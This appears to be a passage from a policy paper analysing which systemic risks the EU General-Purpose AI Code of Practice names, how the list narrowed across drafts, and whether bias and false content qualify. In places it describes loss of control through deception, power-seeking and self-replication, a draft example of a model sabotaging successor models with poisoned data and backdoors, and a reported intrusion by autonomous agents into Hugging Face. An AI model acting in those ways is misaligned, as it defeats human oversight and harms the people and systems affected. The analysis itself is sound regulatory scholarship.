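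The four named risks fully cover only three of the 21 examples. They leave out five, and whether they cover the other 13 depends on how the harm comes about. A signatory may still have to assess any of these last 18 through the Code's separate process for identifying other systemic risks, but the named list guarantees assessment only of the parts it covers.

### Self-replication and training other models

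Recital 110 lists self-replication and the training of other models as risks in their own right, while Appendix 1.4 treats them as possible causes of a different harm, the loss of human control.

The difference matters when people stay in charge. If a company has its model design and train a successor while engineers review each step and can stop the process at any time, the case matches the recital because one model is training another. It falls under the loss of control entry only to the extent that people might lose control of either model.

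*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of national rules, defines loss of control more broadly than the Code does. Its definition covers systems that recursively improve themselves as well as systems that people cannot reliably stop, so recursive self-improvement alone counts as loss of control. A signatory to the Code could find that its model can improve itself and still judge the risk acceptable if it had good evidence that its staff could direct the model and shut it down.

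In practice, signatories will probably have to test for these abilities. The entry names them, and Appendix 1.3 separately lists the capabilities to self-replicate, self-improve and automate AI research, so an assessment of loss of control that ignored them would be hard to defend. But the abilities can also do harm while people remain in control, and the named list doesn't guarantee that signatories will assess those harms. For example, a company might use its models to develop dangerous capabilities faster than anyone could develop safeguards, or to gain great power over its competitors and governments.

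The Code's reporting rules cover a little of this. A signatory's Model Report must describe how people use the model to develop other models, and how the signatory plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including any use of other AI models. The AI Office should therefore learn when a model is being used to train its successor, whether or not the signatory regards this as a risk.

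### Critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure appears in Appendix 1.4 only as a possible target of a cyber-attack. The cyber entry applies if criminals use a model to disable a power grid. If a grid operator relies on a model to balance supply and demand, and the model misreads a sensor and causes a blackout, the cyber entry does not apply because nobody attacked the grid. If the operator then notices the error and switches the model off, nobody has lost control of it either, so the blackout falls under none of the four named risks.

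The causes listed in the entry, such as deception and power-seeking, suggest that loss of control means something narrower than making such errors. Appendix 1.3 also lists "lack of performance reliability" separately from misalignment, which suggests that the drafters distinguished a model that makes mistakes from one that escapes control. A lawyer could argue that people cannot "reliably direct" a model that makes such errors, but that reading would turn almost any malfunction into a loss of control.

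The international text behind this part of the recital seems to cover the wider problem. The Hiroshima Process code of conduct, which the G7 governments adopted in 2023 for developers of advanced AI, includes interference with critical infrastructure under risks to health and safety. The code's text, archived online by ETO AGORA as *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, gives such interference as an example of what may happen when systems interact and use tools. The Future Society's report also lists "autonomous control of critical infrastructure" separately from offensive cyber capabilities. Its lists do not represent a consensus of the participants, but they show that people working on severe AI risks regard the two as different problems.

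According to ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice*, an analysis by a Dutch organisation that took part in the drafting consultations, signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of becoming aware that their model caused it or may have caused it. The deadline for serious harm to a person's health is 15 days. A signatory must therefore report a blackout faster than almost any other incident, yet the list of named risks does not oblige it to assess, before release, the chance that its model will cause one by mistake.

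### Disinformation

Recital 110 refers to both the "facilitation of disinformation" and the spread of false content. The manipulation entry covers only part of each. It would cover a government that used a model to run thousands of fake accounts, each with messages tailored to its readers.

The harmful manipulation risk does not cover false content produced without a plan to distort people's beliefs or behaviour. If a chatbot mistakenly gives millions of people the wrong election date, many of them may fail to vote, but nobody has targeted them. A website that uses a model to mass-produce invented news for advertising revenue is a less clear case. The owner wants clicks and may not care what readers believe. On a natural reading, this is not a strategic distortion of beliefs, although a regulator could argue that it is a strategic distortion of behaviour.

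Appendix 1.3 of the Code lists a model's tendency to hallucinate, or make false statements that no one intended, as a possible source of systemic risk. Signatories have to consider it when they look for risks, and it could contribute to one of the four named risks, for example if a model confidently gave a user instructions that led to a chemical accident. But widespread false information is not itself a named risk. Hacker and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the Code explicitly recognises hallucinations as a potential systemic risk that providers must assess.

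The tests in use do not always stay within this boundary. For manipulation, *An Open Pipeline* uses SocialHarmBench, a set of requests for harmful social and political content drawn from 34 countries and two centuries. It also rates how a model responds to scenarios that argue for limiting a human right. Both tests cover more political harm than the Code requires, but they do not directly measure whether a model can change the beliefs of a large population, which is the entry's central concern.

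### Discrimination

Discrimination comes up briefly in the last sentence of the manipulation entry, according to which capabilities for manipulation could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights, "including exploitation based on protected characteristics". Protected characteristics are attributes such as sex, ethnic origin and religion. The entry would cover a campaign that used people's religion to frighten them away from voting.

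The harmful manipulation risk would not cover a model that consistently scored job applicants with foreign names lower. Employers might use that model to sort millions of applications, but nobody would be trying to persuade or deceive the applicants, and most of them would never know that a model had assessed them. Hacker and colleagues describe the same danger in hiring, lending and content moderation, where many products can inherit a bias from a single model. The recital's phrase "harmful bias and discrimination" usually refers to this kind of bias, which Appendix 1.4 does not include.

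Hacker and colleagues call the absence of fundamental rights from the four named risks a "fundamental rights gap". But ALLAI welcomed the final text because the Code no longer treats risks to fundamental rights as secondary and includes them in the process for identifying systemic risk.

ALLAI's view is accurate for Appendix 1.1, which treats risks to fundamental rights the same as risks to health, safety, public security and society, and gives non-discrimination as an example. But Hacker and colleagues are right about which risks are certain to be assessed. Under Appendix 1.4, signatories always assess the four named risks, and they assess other risks only if they identify them.

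### Privacy, illegal content and other omissions

No entry in Appendix 1.4 mentions privacy. A model might reveal personal data from its training material, or work out a person's health or sexuality from a few ordinary messages. The manipulation entry would apply if somebody then used the information to influence a large population, but the loss of privacy alone would not be enough.

The named risks also leave out illegal content such as child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, both of which Appendix 1.1 mentions. None of the four entries would have required xAI, a signatory of the chapter, to assess in advance the risk that Grok would produce sexualised images of real people. Such images can do great harm without any strategic attempt to change beliefs or behaviour.

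The four named risks cover accidents only if they involve CBRN materials or follow from a loss of control. They would not cover an accident in which a model gave thousands of patients incorrect doses of a common medicine.

The gaps for economic security and chain reactions can overlap. Hacker and colleagues describe a case in which several financial institutions use models trained on similar data, and the models make the market more volatile by reacting to a shock in the same way. Each model might work as designed, and each institution might be able to switch its own model off. The Code covers this danger elsewhere. Appendix 1.3 lists poor coordination between models as a source of systemic risk, and Appendix 1.2 lists "compounding or cascading" effects as a characteristic that can help make a risk systemic. Recital 110 instead treats a chain reaction as a risk in itself.

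Many of the recital's other examples also appear outside Appendix 1.4. Bias and control of physical systems are among the sources of risk, while privacy, economic security and harm to critical sectors are among the examples in Appendix 1.1. The Code also adds examples that the recital lacks, including concentration of power and the welfare of animals and other non-humans. The omissions from Appendix 1.4 were therefore probably deliberate, since most of the missing harms appear a page or two earlier.

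### The reason the Appendix gives for the selection

Appendix 1.4 explains the choice of the four risks in one introductory sentence. The drafters based them on the types of risk in Appendix 1.1, considered the nature and sources of systemic risk, and took "international approaches" into account, as Article 56 and Recital 110 provide. They do not explain how much weight each consideration had or why they rejected any particular risk.

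The types of risk cannot explain why the Code names these four, because the types are the Act's five protected interests and nearly every example in Recital 110 affects at least one of them. The nature of the risks explains more. Besides the three conditions in Article 3(65), Appendix 1.2 lists six contributing characteristics. The risk may grow with a model's capabilities, grow with its reach, materialise quickly, cascade, be hard to reverse, or allow a few people to cause disproportionate harm. A biological attack has nearly all of these characteristics. Biased hiring grows with reach and may be hard to reverse, but it usually happens gradually and through many separate decisions. The six characteristics therefore fit sudden and extreme harms better, although the Code does not require a risk to have any minimum number of them.

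The sources give less support for the omissions. Appendix 1.3 includes capabilities for cyber offence, CBRN weapons, manipulation and evading human oversight, each of which corresponds to a named risk. It also includes capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights", which correspond to none of the named risks.

The appeal to international approaches explains the list's inclusions better than its omissions. Recital 110 has almost the same wording on self-replication, bias, privacy, disinformation and chain reactions as the copy of the G7 code of conduct published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Simply following the G7 would have produced a longer list. Later work doesn't settle which risks belong on the list. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* gives special status to only two risks, CBRN and loss of control, because it treats them as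 inherent to advanced general-purpose capabilities. The Future Society's report has seven categories, including one for human rights and justice.

A more likely explanation is the drafters' view of the law. In their statement in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, the chairs called specificity to the most advanced capabilities the core of the Act's definition, and drafters who held that view would naturally name the risks that seem to grow most clearly with capability. But Appendix 1.4 provides only that the four "are treated as" specified systemic risks for the purpose of identification, not that they meet the definition and the others fail it. A signatory therefore cannot avoid assessing cyber offence by arguing that older models help attackers just as much, and leaving privacy off the list does not prove that harm to privacy can never be systemic.

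The law firm Gilbert + Tobin reports another reason, which the drafters gave when an earlier draft moved fundamental rights off the core list. They argued that people can use a general-purpose model in many ways its developer knows nothing about, so the companies that build products on it should be responsible for those risks. This is a good argument about biased hiring software, where the employer and the software company know much more about the use than the model's provider does. It is a less convincing reason to treat discrimination differently from manipulation or cyber offence, which also depend on what other people do with the model.

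## How the list changed from the first draft to the final text

The AI Office published three drafts of the Code, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, before the final text of July 2025. The list of risks that signatories must always assess shrank from six to five and then to four. The rules for all other risks changed with every version. The final text requires signatories to search for other risks, but it did not restore any of the dropped risks to the list.

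| Version | Risks that signatories must always assess | Status of other risks | Wording that decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | A suggestion that other areas, such as public health, could qualify | Providers draw on the list as the basis for their assessment |
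| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | A second list of "additional risks for consideration" | "commit to treating the following as systemic risks" for the five; "commit to considering", but also "encouraged" and "invited", for the rest |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control | An appendix of other types "for potential consideration" | "shall select" for the four; "Where it can be reasonably foreseen" for the rest |
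| Final text, July 2025 | CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | A compulsory search for other systemic risks, starting from broad types of harm | The four "are treated as" specified systemic risks; other risks count once a signatory identifies them |

### Six risks in November 2024

The first draft came out on 14 November 2024, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The chairs had begun work only the month before and admitted that the text was light on detail. *EU AI Office publishes a first draft*, a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, lists the six types of systemic risk in the first row of the table. Discrimination and automated AI research each had their own entry.

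Law firms disagreed about how binding the list was. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Releases First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a taxonomy that providers "must draw from" when they assess and reduce systemic risk. Perkins Coie wrote that providers "should align" their assessments with the categories. DLA Piper called the list guidance on risks that "may" meet the Act's definition. Under all three readings, discrimination had the same status as biological weapons.

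In the preamble to the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), signatories also recognise that the absence of a specific measure does not free them from responsibility for systemic risks as they emerge. The second and third drafts contain almost the same sentence, so none of the three presented its list of risks as complete.

At this stage, the EU AI Office used its feedback form, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), to ask participants which risks it should prioritise "for addition to the main taxonomy" and how the taxonomy should deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. Participants had two weeks to reply and could write up to 500 characters for each answer on the taxonomy, compared with 2,000 for each answer on copyright. The AI Office received 354 submissions.

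### Five risks and a second list in December 2024

The second draft followed on 19 December 2024 (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). The drafters cut the main list to five entries by moving automated AI research into the entry on loss of control, which they renamed "loss of human oversight". Discrimination stayed on the list. The drafters also created a second tier, which every later version has kept in some form.

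In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), signatories "commit to treating" the five selected risks as systemic. A second tier of risks has three groups. One covers infrastructure and reliability, including harm from malfunctions, from control of physical systems and from dependence on a small number of models. Another covers fundamental rights, including privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. The last covers other large-scale harm, for example to health, democratic processes, economic stability or the environment.

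The first draft is inconsistent about how much attention signatories should give the second tier. In the section that lists these risks, signatories "commit to considering" them. In the section on risk identification, the draft only encourages signatories to consider other risks and invites them to draw on the list, so a signatory that ignored privacy, for example, would have broken the first provision but not the second.

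Once a signatory identified a risk from any tier, however, it had to set risk tiers for that risk, including at least one level it would regard as unacceptable.

MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* objected to the discretion this left to companies. It singled out election interference, because a provider would have considerable freedom to decide whether a case was serious enough to count, and called it risky to settle such an issue through a code of practice. This criticism concerned one of the five mandatory risks, so putting a risk on the main list did not satisfy every critic.

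The second draft also gives the chairs' fullest account of how they chose the risks. They started from the Act's definition and added four features of the harm, such as speed and irreversibility, all of which remain in the final Appendix 1.2. They then applied three practical considerations: whether major international frameworks recognise the risk, whether a provider can meaningfully assess it at the model level, and whether someone has already shown that aspects of it can be assessed.

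In December 2024, the chairs included discrimination among the risks they selected, using considerations such as whether a risk was specific to high-impact capabilities and whether model providers could assess it. They did not claim that every risk satisfied every consideration, so the selection does not prove that they thought discrimination met the strictest reading of the Act's definition. But it does show that they did not then regard discrimination as a matter only for the companies that build products.

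The draft discrimination entry covered the use of models in high-stakes automated decisions that could illegally disadvantage large numbers of people, as well as discriminatory patterns that pass from one model into many products. It excluded lawful expression and intentional misuse, so it would have covered an employer who unknowingly bought biased software but not one who deliberately used a model to reject foreign applicants. The entry described risks from "model propensities", meaning a model's tendencies, which may have made it easier to challenge later because Article 3(65) refers to capabilities.

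In an information box, the AI Office also suggested that the lists "might ultimately be better placed" in its own guidelines, because "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that do not sign the Code. Guidelines would have set out the regulator's view for the whole industry, including Meta, which did not sign. The drafters kept the lists in the Code, so the four named risks bind only signatories.

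### Four risks in March 2025

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed discrimination from the main list. It kept cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which signatories "shall select" for assessment. Non-discrimination became one of several examples in Appendix 1.2, "Other types of risks for potential consideration in the selection of systemic ...", which also includes privacy, child sexual abuse material, critical infrastructure, financial stability and false content.

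Measure II.3.1 of the draft was stricter than the title, which made these risks sound entirely optional. Under the measure, a signatory "shall additionally select" any other systemic risk that it could reasonably foresee its model posing, provided the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The test was objective, so a company could not easily excuse itself by claiming that it had not thought about bias. But the measure did not require signatories to search for such risks. They had to consult the appendix only "as appropriate", and they did not have to list candidate risks before concluding that no others were foreseeable.

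The chairs' notes suggested that assessing risks beyond the four was optional. The chairs wrote that the draft could accommodate additional risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future". They also made risk tiers compulsory only for the four, saying stakeholders had told them that tiers might not suit other risks. Signatories still had to document in their Model Reports how they had selected risks, which would have given the AI Office a record to question.

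The chairs gave two reasons for the shorter list. They had "sharpened" it to focus on risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. They also stressed that some risks they had previously considered were serious, but that other laws dealt with them better. They named the AI Act's chapters on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which sets competition-style rules for the largest online platforms.

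The first reason is about what the definition means, and the second is about who should address discrimination. Whether another law covered discrimination would not matter if it fell outside Article 3(65), and if it fell inside, the other law would not remove the duty in Article 55. The chairs did not explain which reason was decisive, or why an entry they had included three months earlier no longer qualified.

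The Code's drafters defended the open-ended appendix as protection against "locking in an inappropriately small set of systemic risks" at a time of high uncertainty. They may well have been sincere, since a fixed list soon becomes outdated when models change quickly. But this protection depended on providers adding risks themselves.

### Objections in March and April 2025

The lawmakers who had negotiated the Act were among the first to object. Their letter to the Commission became public on 25 March 2025, five days before comments on the third draft were due. According to *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter led by the children's rights charity 5Rights Foundation, the senders included the Spanish presidency, which had represented the member states in the negotiations, and the European Parliament's rapporteur and shadow rapporteurs, who handled the law for Parliament and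 its political groups. The lawmakers rejected the view that systemic risks must emerge from high-impact capabilities. They also argued that the reach and negative effects described in the definition already make a risk significant, without further narrowing by severity.

The negotiators wrote the definition, so their account of what they intended carries political weight. It carries less legal weight because courts start from the adopted wording, in which the negotiators left the phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities".

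The European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, made a similar complaint in March. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that Recital 110 names harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy, and that the draft had put all of them on the optional list. CDT blamed a narrow reading of the Act, under which a risk is systemic only if high-impact capabilities cause it. CDT was right, as the chairs' first reason for the shorter list shows.

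The joint letter of April 2025 went furthest. Its 16 signatories wanted the list of types of systemic risk to include child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent and risks to fundamental rights. They included CDT Europe, the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19, Avaaz, The Future Society and several academics, and they addressed the letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology.

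They predicted several practical consequences if the draft stood:

- Companies would choose which risks to assess, when they should be investigating their models for risks.
- Responsibility would move to the companies that build products on the models.
- Independent external assessors would examine only the risks that the provider had already identified.
- Providers could withhold information from those product companies about risks they had not selected.
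- The Code would be a poor model for a later technical standard, because it would mention fundamental rights only for information.

The third draft required most signatories to obtain an outside assessment before releasing a model, but the assessors' task was based on the risks the provider had selected. An assessor could therefore find that a company had tested poorly for cyber offence, but it was not part of the task to report that the company had never tested for bias.

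The letter exaggerated in two places. It described the assessment of unlisted risks as optional, which fits the title of the appendix and the chairs' notes but not Measure II.3.1. It also described child sexual abuse material and intimate images as newly downgraded, although the second draft had already put both in its second tier. The change in March mainly softened the wording on these two risks. Discrimination was the only fundamental-rights risk that lost a guaranteed assessment.

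The letter also answered the arguments in an explainer that the chairs had published with the third draft. It quoted the explainer as aiming to "make the AI Act compliance as easy as possible" with a kind of safety framework that many companies already used. The explainer cited frameworks from companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The signatories replied that only one of the cited frameworks seriously addressed human rights and child sexual abuse content. They added that Meta's and Google's left out bias and discrimination.

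This exchange suggests a reason for the shorter list, though the Code does not mention it. If the drafters wanted companies to build on their existing frameworks, they had a reason to prefer the risks those frameworks already covered. The second draft's preference for risks with an "established practice" of assessment also favoured those risks. Such a preference is not improper, since a company can test well only for risks that someone knows how to test for, but it gives priority to the risks that AI companies chose to study first.

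The chairs argued that fundamental-rights risks arise mainly in finished products. The letter's signatories replied that the Act requires model providers to assess all systemic risks over the whole life of a model, whatever duties others may have. They also argued that identifying risks at the model level is practical, citing a list of hazards for general-purpose models from MLCommons, an engineering consortium.

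### What companies asked for

The published drafts give only indirect evidence of what industry asked for. The chairs met providers in dedicated workshops, in addition to the working groups open to all participants, and received another 336 submissions on the second draft. But when they explained a change, they usually credited "stakeholder feedback" without saying whose. They gave that explanation for making risk tiers optional for unlisted risks and for changing "loss of human oversight" back to "loss of control".

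According to the civil society letter, the chairs were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up". This is one side's view of the negotiations, but it is plausible, because a voluntary code is useful only if companies sign it, and the chairs openly wanted compliance to be easy. However, some of the same notes record changes that made the Code clearer or removed duplicated work, which almost any participant would have welcomed. The drafts do not link the removal of discrimination to a request from a particular company.

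### A compulsory search in July 2025

The final text kept the four named risks but changed the process for identifying systemic risks. In the third draft, a signatory first selected the four and then added any others it could foresee. Under the final text, it has to list risks that could stem from its model and be systemic, starting from broad types of harm that include harm to fundamental rights, and then decide which of them are systemic. The final text also dropped the words "for potential consideration".

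This fixed the main weakness of Measure II.3.1, the lack of a duty to search. A signatory can now leave out bias only after considering it. The final text also restored reach as a relevant characteristic in Appendix 1.2, after the third draft omitted it from its list of considerations about the nature of a risk. This strengthens the case for including harms such as discrimination, which grow with the number of employers or banks that rely on one model.

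The critics therefore got part of what they asked for. The April 2025 letter demanded that fundamental rights and child sexual abuse material appear on "the list of types of systemic risk". Both now appear among the types of risk in Appendix 1.1, but signatories do not have to conclude that either is systemic. ALLAI's approval of the final text responds to the list in Appendix 1.1, while Hacker and colleagues' complaint about a gap in fundamental rights responds to the list of four named risks. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the letters influenced the drafters.

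### Automated AI research, from a risk to a cause

Automated AI research left the main list earlier than discrimination did, and its removal drew much less protest. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's draft AI Code* describes the first draft's entry as covering the use of models in AI research that could greatly increase the pace of AI development and lead to unpredictable results. This risk could exist without a company losing control of anything.

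The second draft made the same concern an example within loss of human oversight. The example still mentioned greatly accelerated research, but the heading covered "the inability to oversee and control" powerful autonomous models, so it was no longer clear whether rapid progress under human supervision counted.

The third draft gave autonomous AI research its own sentence in the entry on loss of control. The entry "further includes" the ability to conduct such research where it could lead to the unpredictable emergence of new models without adequate safeguards. This moved the focus from speed to unprepared release, but the draft still treated the ability as part of the risk. The draft's example of an unacceptable risk tier for loss of control also concerned AI development. It described a model that sabotages future models by poisoning their training data and inserting backdoors into code.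 The chairs warned that the example was meant to illustrate structure and did not imply endorsement.

The final text removed that sentence and kept AI research only as a possible cause of losing control. Together, the three small changes removed the guarantee that fast AI research would be assessed when it remains under human supervision.

### Manipulation, from public debate to individual decisions and back

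Manipulation was on the main list in every version, but what it covered changed. The first draft's entry was the widest, covering election interference, loss of trust in the media and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge", according to Gilbert + Tobin. Perkins Coie's summary also mentions large-scale misinformation. That word usually means false content that isn't intended to deceive, so a chatbot that mistakenly gives voters the wrong election date would have fit naturally in the first draft's entry. The final entry leaves that case out.

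The second draft required the risk to involve manipulation, so accidental falsehoods no longer fitted easily. It also dropped loss of trust in the media. Its examples were large-scale election interference and coordinated, sophisticated campaigns that distort public discourse, knowledge and behaviour.

The third draft shifted the entry's focus from public debate to individual choices. The entry now covered the "targeted distortion" of people's behaviour that leads them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm on a large scale. The draft removed elections from the entry and added large-scale fraud, exploitation based on protected characteristics and the manipulation of high-stakes decision-makers.

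The drafters also borrowed from the AI Act's ban on manipulative AI systems. As a guide, the risk existed unless a signatory could rule out, without reasonable doubt, that a product built on its model could use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, whatever the intentions of the company behind the product. Few providers of a fluent chatbot could have met that standard, so almost every signatory would have had to accept that the risk existed.

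The final text again mentions large populations, beliefs as well as behaviour, and democratic processes. It drops the strict guide, the requirement that a person take a different decision, and the explicit mention of large-scale fraud, and it replaces "targeted" with "strategic". The July entry therefore fits political propaganda better than the March one, because a campaign can change what people believe without pushing any of them into an identifiable harmful decision.

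## Whether the omitted risks meet the Act's definition

The drafters dropped discrimination from the mandatory list in March 2025, and they had already removed accidental falsehoods from the entry on manipulation. Whether these harms are systemic risks still depends on Article 3(65) of the AI Act, which the drafters could interpret but not amend.

Two of the omitted harms make good test cases. One is biased output at scale, as when hundreds of employers use products built on a model that gives lower ratings to job applicants with foreign names. The other is false content that reaches many people without anyone trying to manipulate them, as when a chatbot gives millions of people wrong information about medicines or voting.

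The Commission's public statements favour a wide reading of the definition, at least for fundamental rights. In a July 2025 press release quoted by ASIS International, it gave "risks to fundamental rights and safety" as examples of systemic risks. In August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), it listed threats to fundamental rights beside the four named risks as large-scale harms that providers of the most advanced models must address. The Commission therefore doesn't regard the four as a complete list. But it didn't explain in either statement which threats to fundamental rights meet the conditions of Article 3(65), and the risk from a biased model has to meet all of them.

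### Harms that weaker models also cause

The main legal argument for limiting the list to four risks is that the Act requires a systemic risk to be "specific to" high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues acknowledge that machine-learning systems have made biased decisions since the 2010s. Small language models also invent facts. If less capable models can cause a harm, it is hard to call that harm specific to the most capable ones.

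The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) support the premise of this argument. A provider can contest its model's classification by showing that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. This procedure would make little sense if a model well below the frontier could pose a systemic risk simply by being biased. The Commission intends to base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind providers and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

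However, the argument is weaker than it seems, because people can also use older models to attempt cyberattacks, and cyber offence is on the list. On the level reading, which Hacker and colleagues think prevails, a harm that exists with weaker models still qualifies if it is significantly more likely or more severe with the most advanced ones. Whether it is so is a factual question, and the answer can differ between harms.

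In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Soares describes it as the first reported case of an autonomous agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation, and experts saw it as both a loss of control and a use of models for cyberattacks. Nobody had reported such an operation by earlier, weaker models, so the link to advanced capabilities is fairly clear. The intrusion is good evidence for keeping cyber offence and loss of control on the Code's list, but it isn't evidence for leaving other risks off, because Article 3(65) does not limit the number of systemic risks or rank them against each other.

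### Whether bias grows with capability

Research is mixed on whether bias grows with model size. Hacker and colleagues cite work by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in which larger models could show less of certain explicit biases after training on feedback from people or other models. They also cite Kumar and colleagues (2024), who found that implicit bias seemed to increase with size in Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT models. Implicit bias appears in a model's associations and choices rather than in openly prejudiced statements. A larger comparison by Jeong and colleagues (2024) found that bias depended heavily on the model and the context, and that larger models were not necessarily fairer.

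For the job applicants, implicit bias matters more. A model that ranks applications can put the same people at the bottom every time without writing anything offensive. If this bias does grow with a model's size, biased hiring could meet the level reading. But size is only a rough substitute for capabilities, and studies from 2024 cover models that are now far behind the leaders, so a provider would have to test its current model against weaker ones.

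It would also have to decide how to treat the training that reduces explicit bias. The guidelines do not allow a provider to escape classification by arguing that its safeguards have removed the systemic risk. That rule is about classifying models, but applied by analogy to a single risk, it would require a provider to judge how biased its model would be without the corrective training. This extension is sensible but hard to carry out, because the same feedback training also makes the model useful.

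Hacker and colleagues also argue that the most advanced models are likely to be applied in more settings and that users trust them more, so the same bias does more damage. Supporters of the short list can answer that this describes a model's popularity, while Article 3(65) requires a link to its capabilities. That is only partly right, because wide use can itself be an effect of capability. An employer lets a model sort thousands of job applications because the model is good enough to read them. But where a cheap older model would do the job equally well, which is probably common in simple screening, there is no such link.

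In the September 2025 draft of their paper, Hacker and colleagues conclude from this that large-scale discrimination does count as a systemic risk. The abstract of the 2026 version, reproduced by the Social Science Research Council, instead lists discrimination at scale among the harms that fall "outside current definitions", though they would like the law to cover it. The most defensible position is an intermediate one, that bias is a systemic risk of a particular model if tests show that the model is significantly more biased than weaker ones, or if its capabilities lead people to hand over decisions that they would not have given to a weaker model.

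### Why false content has a weaker claim

Hallucinations become rarer as models improve, which makes the specificity condition much harder to meet. In a test by Chelli and colleagues (2024), which Hacker and colleagues cite, GPT-3.5 produced false information in 40% of cases and the more capable GPT-4 in 29%. Other research they cite found that larger and newer models invent less, and one estimate puts the reduction at about 3% a year. These models are old by now, but the direction of the trend is what matters under Article 3(65). Hacker and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are "clearly" not specific to the most advanced models and would qualify only under the broad presence reading, which they do not expect regulators or courts to adopt.

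A critic of the short list could reply by counting total errors instead of the error rate. Suppose a weak model answers a million questions and gets 10% wrong, while a strong one answers ten million and gets 5% wrong. The strong model has half the error rate but gives five times as many wrong answers, 500,000 compared with 100,000. Its errors may also be more harmful, because people check a model's answers less once they have learned to rely on it. The Act defines risk as probability combined with severity, so both effects are relevant.

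Hacker and colleagues reason this way about discrimination, counting wider use and greater trust as reasons to link the harm to advanced models, but they don't apply the same reasoning to hallucinations. If use that results from a model's capabilities can make bias systemic, it can do the same for false answers. The evidence for the two harms differs, however, since implicit bias may increase with the size of a model while the rate of hallucination falls. The case for treating false content as systemic therefore depends entirely on the argument about use and reliance, and nobody has yet shown that total harm rises faster than accuracy improves.

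Recital 110 helps the critics a little. It mentions the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content", and if Article 3(65) could never cover accidental falsehoods, the word "false" would have little effect beyond deliberate disinformation. A court could accept the argument about total harm for this reason. But the recital cannot make up for missing evidence, and news invented for advertising revenue is still hard to fit within the definition, because cheap models already write well enough to produce it.

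### Reach and the effect on the market

Critics of the short list have a stronger case on the second condition, a significant impact on the Union market. Reach can be enough to meet it, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* interprets this as the model's reach. It says the compute threshold suggests that a model could significantly affect the market "due to its reach or potential negative effects". On this view, the most popular chatbots would meet the condition for both biased and false output, without separate evidence of economic loss.

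A model's reach does not help a harm meet the specificity condition, though, unless people use the model widely because of what it can do. Reach alone is therefore not enough to make a harm systemic. The Code does give reach some weight at the start of the process, since its preamble asks signatories to consider "current adoption rates" when they identify systemic risks.

Bias could also qualify through its negative effects, even if "market" has a purely economic meaning, because it causes ordinary economic losses. Hacker and colleagues describe how biased hiring tools keep qualified people out of jobs they would do well, and how biased credit scoring and insurance pricing restrict access to capital and hold back new businesses. People who expect unfair treatment may also stop using digital services. However, Article 3(65) requires a "significant" impact, and Hacker and colleagues do not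 estimate the size of these losses, so it is plausible but unproven that bias meets this requirement.

False content fits the Act's definition less easily. Wrong answers about medicines or investments could cost people a great deal of money, but a false answer about voting would not. The false answer about voting could still count under the broad reading of "market", or because of its reach.

Both harms meet the value chain condition, as almost any serious defect in a model does.

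### Whether the harm comes from the model or the product

Another argument for the short list is that these harms depend on the product more than on the model. An employer decides to use a model for hiring, writes its instructions and chooses whether a person reviews the results. The maker of the model usually knows nothing about the vacancy or the applicants. Jeong and colleagues' finding that bias varies with context supports this argument.

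Article 3(65) does not require the model to be the only cause of the harm. It covers risks that spread down the value chain, so lawmakers expected the harm to happen in products. Recital 110 lists a model's reliability and fairness among the influences on systemic risk, and both are at least partly properties of the model. Signatories of the Code also recognise that their assessments should cover, as far as reasonably foreseeable, the other software into which companies may build the model. The European Commission's version of the chapter's preamble explains that this software influences the model's effects.

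For false content, the argument about products is particularly weak. Magesh and colleagues (2025), whom Hacker and colleagues cite, found that specialised legal tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false information in 17% and 33% of cases. Both companies sell accurate information to lawyers and have strong reasons to prevent such errors. Retrieval, a common remedy in which the product looks up documents before the model answers, reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. If companies with large legal databases cannot remove the defect, a small company that builds a customer-service chatbot is unlikely to do better.

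Model providers are well placed to reduce false answers, which become less frequent as models improve. Bias may get worse in some respects, but providers can see only part of it. The product's role does not take either harm outside the definition. It affects how much a provider can reasonably do about the harm, which the later steps of the assessment consider.

### Whether anyone can measure these harms

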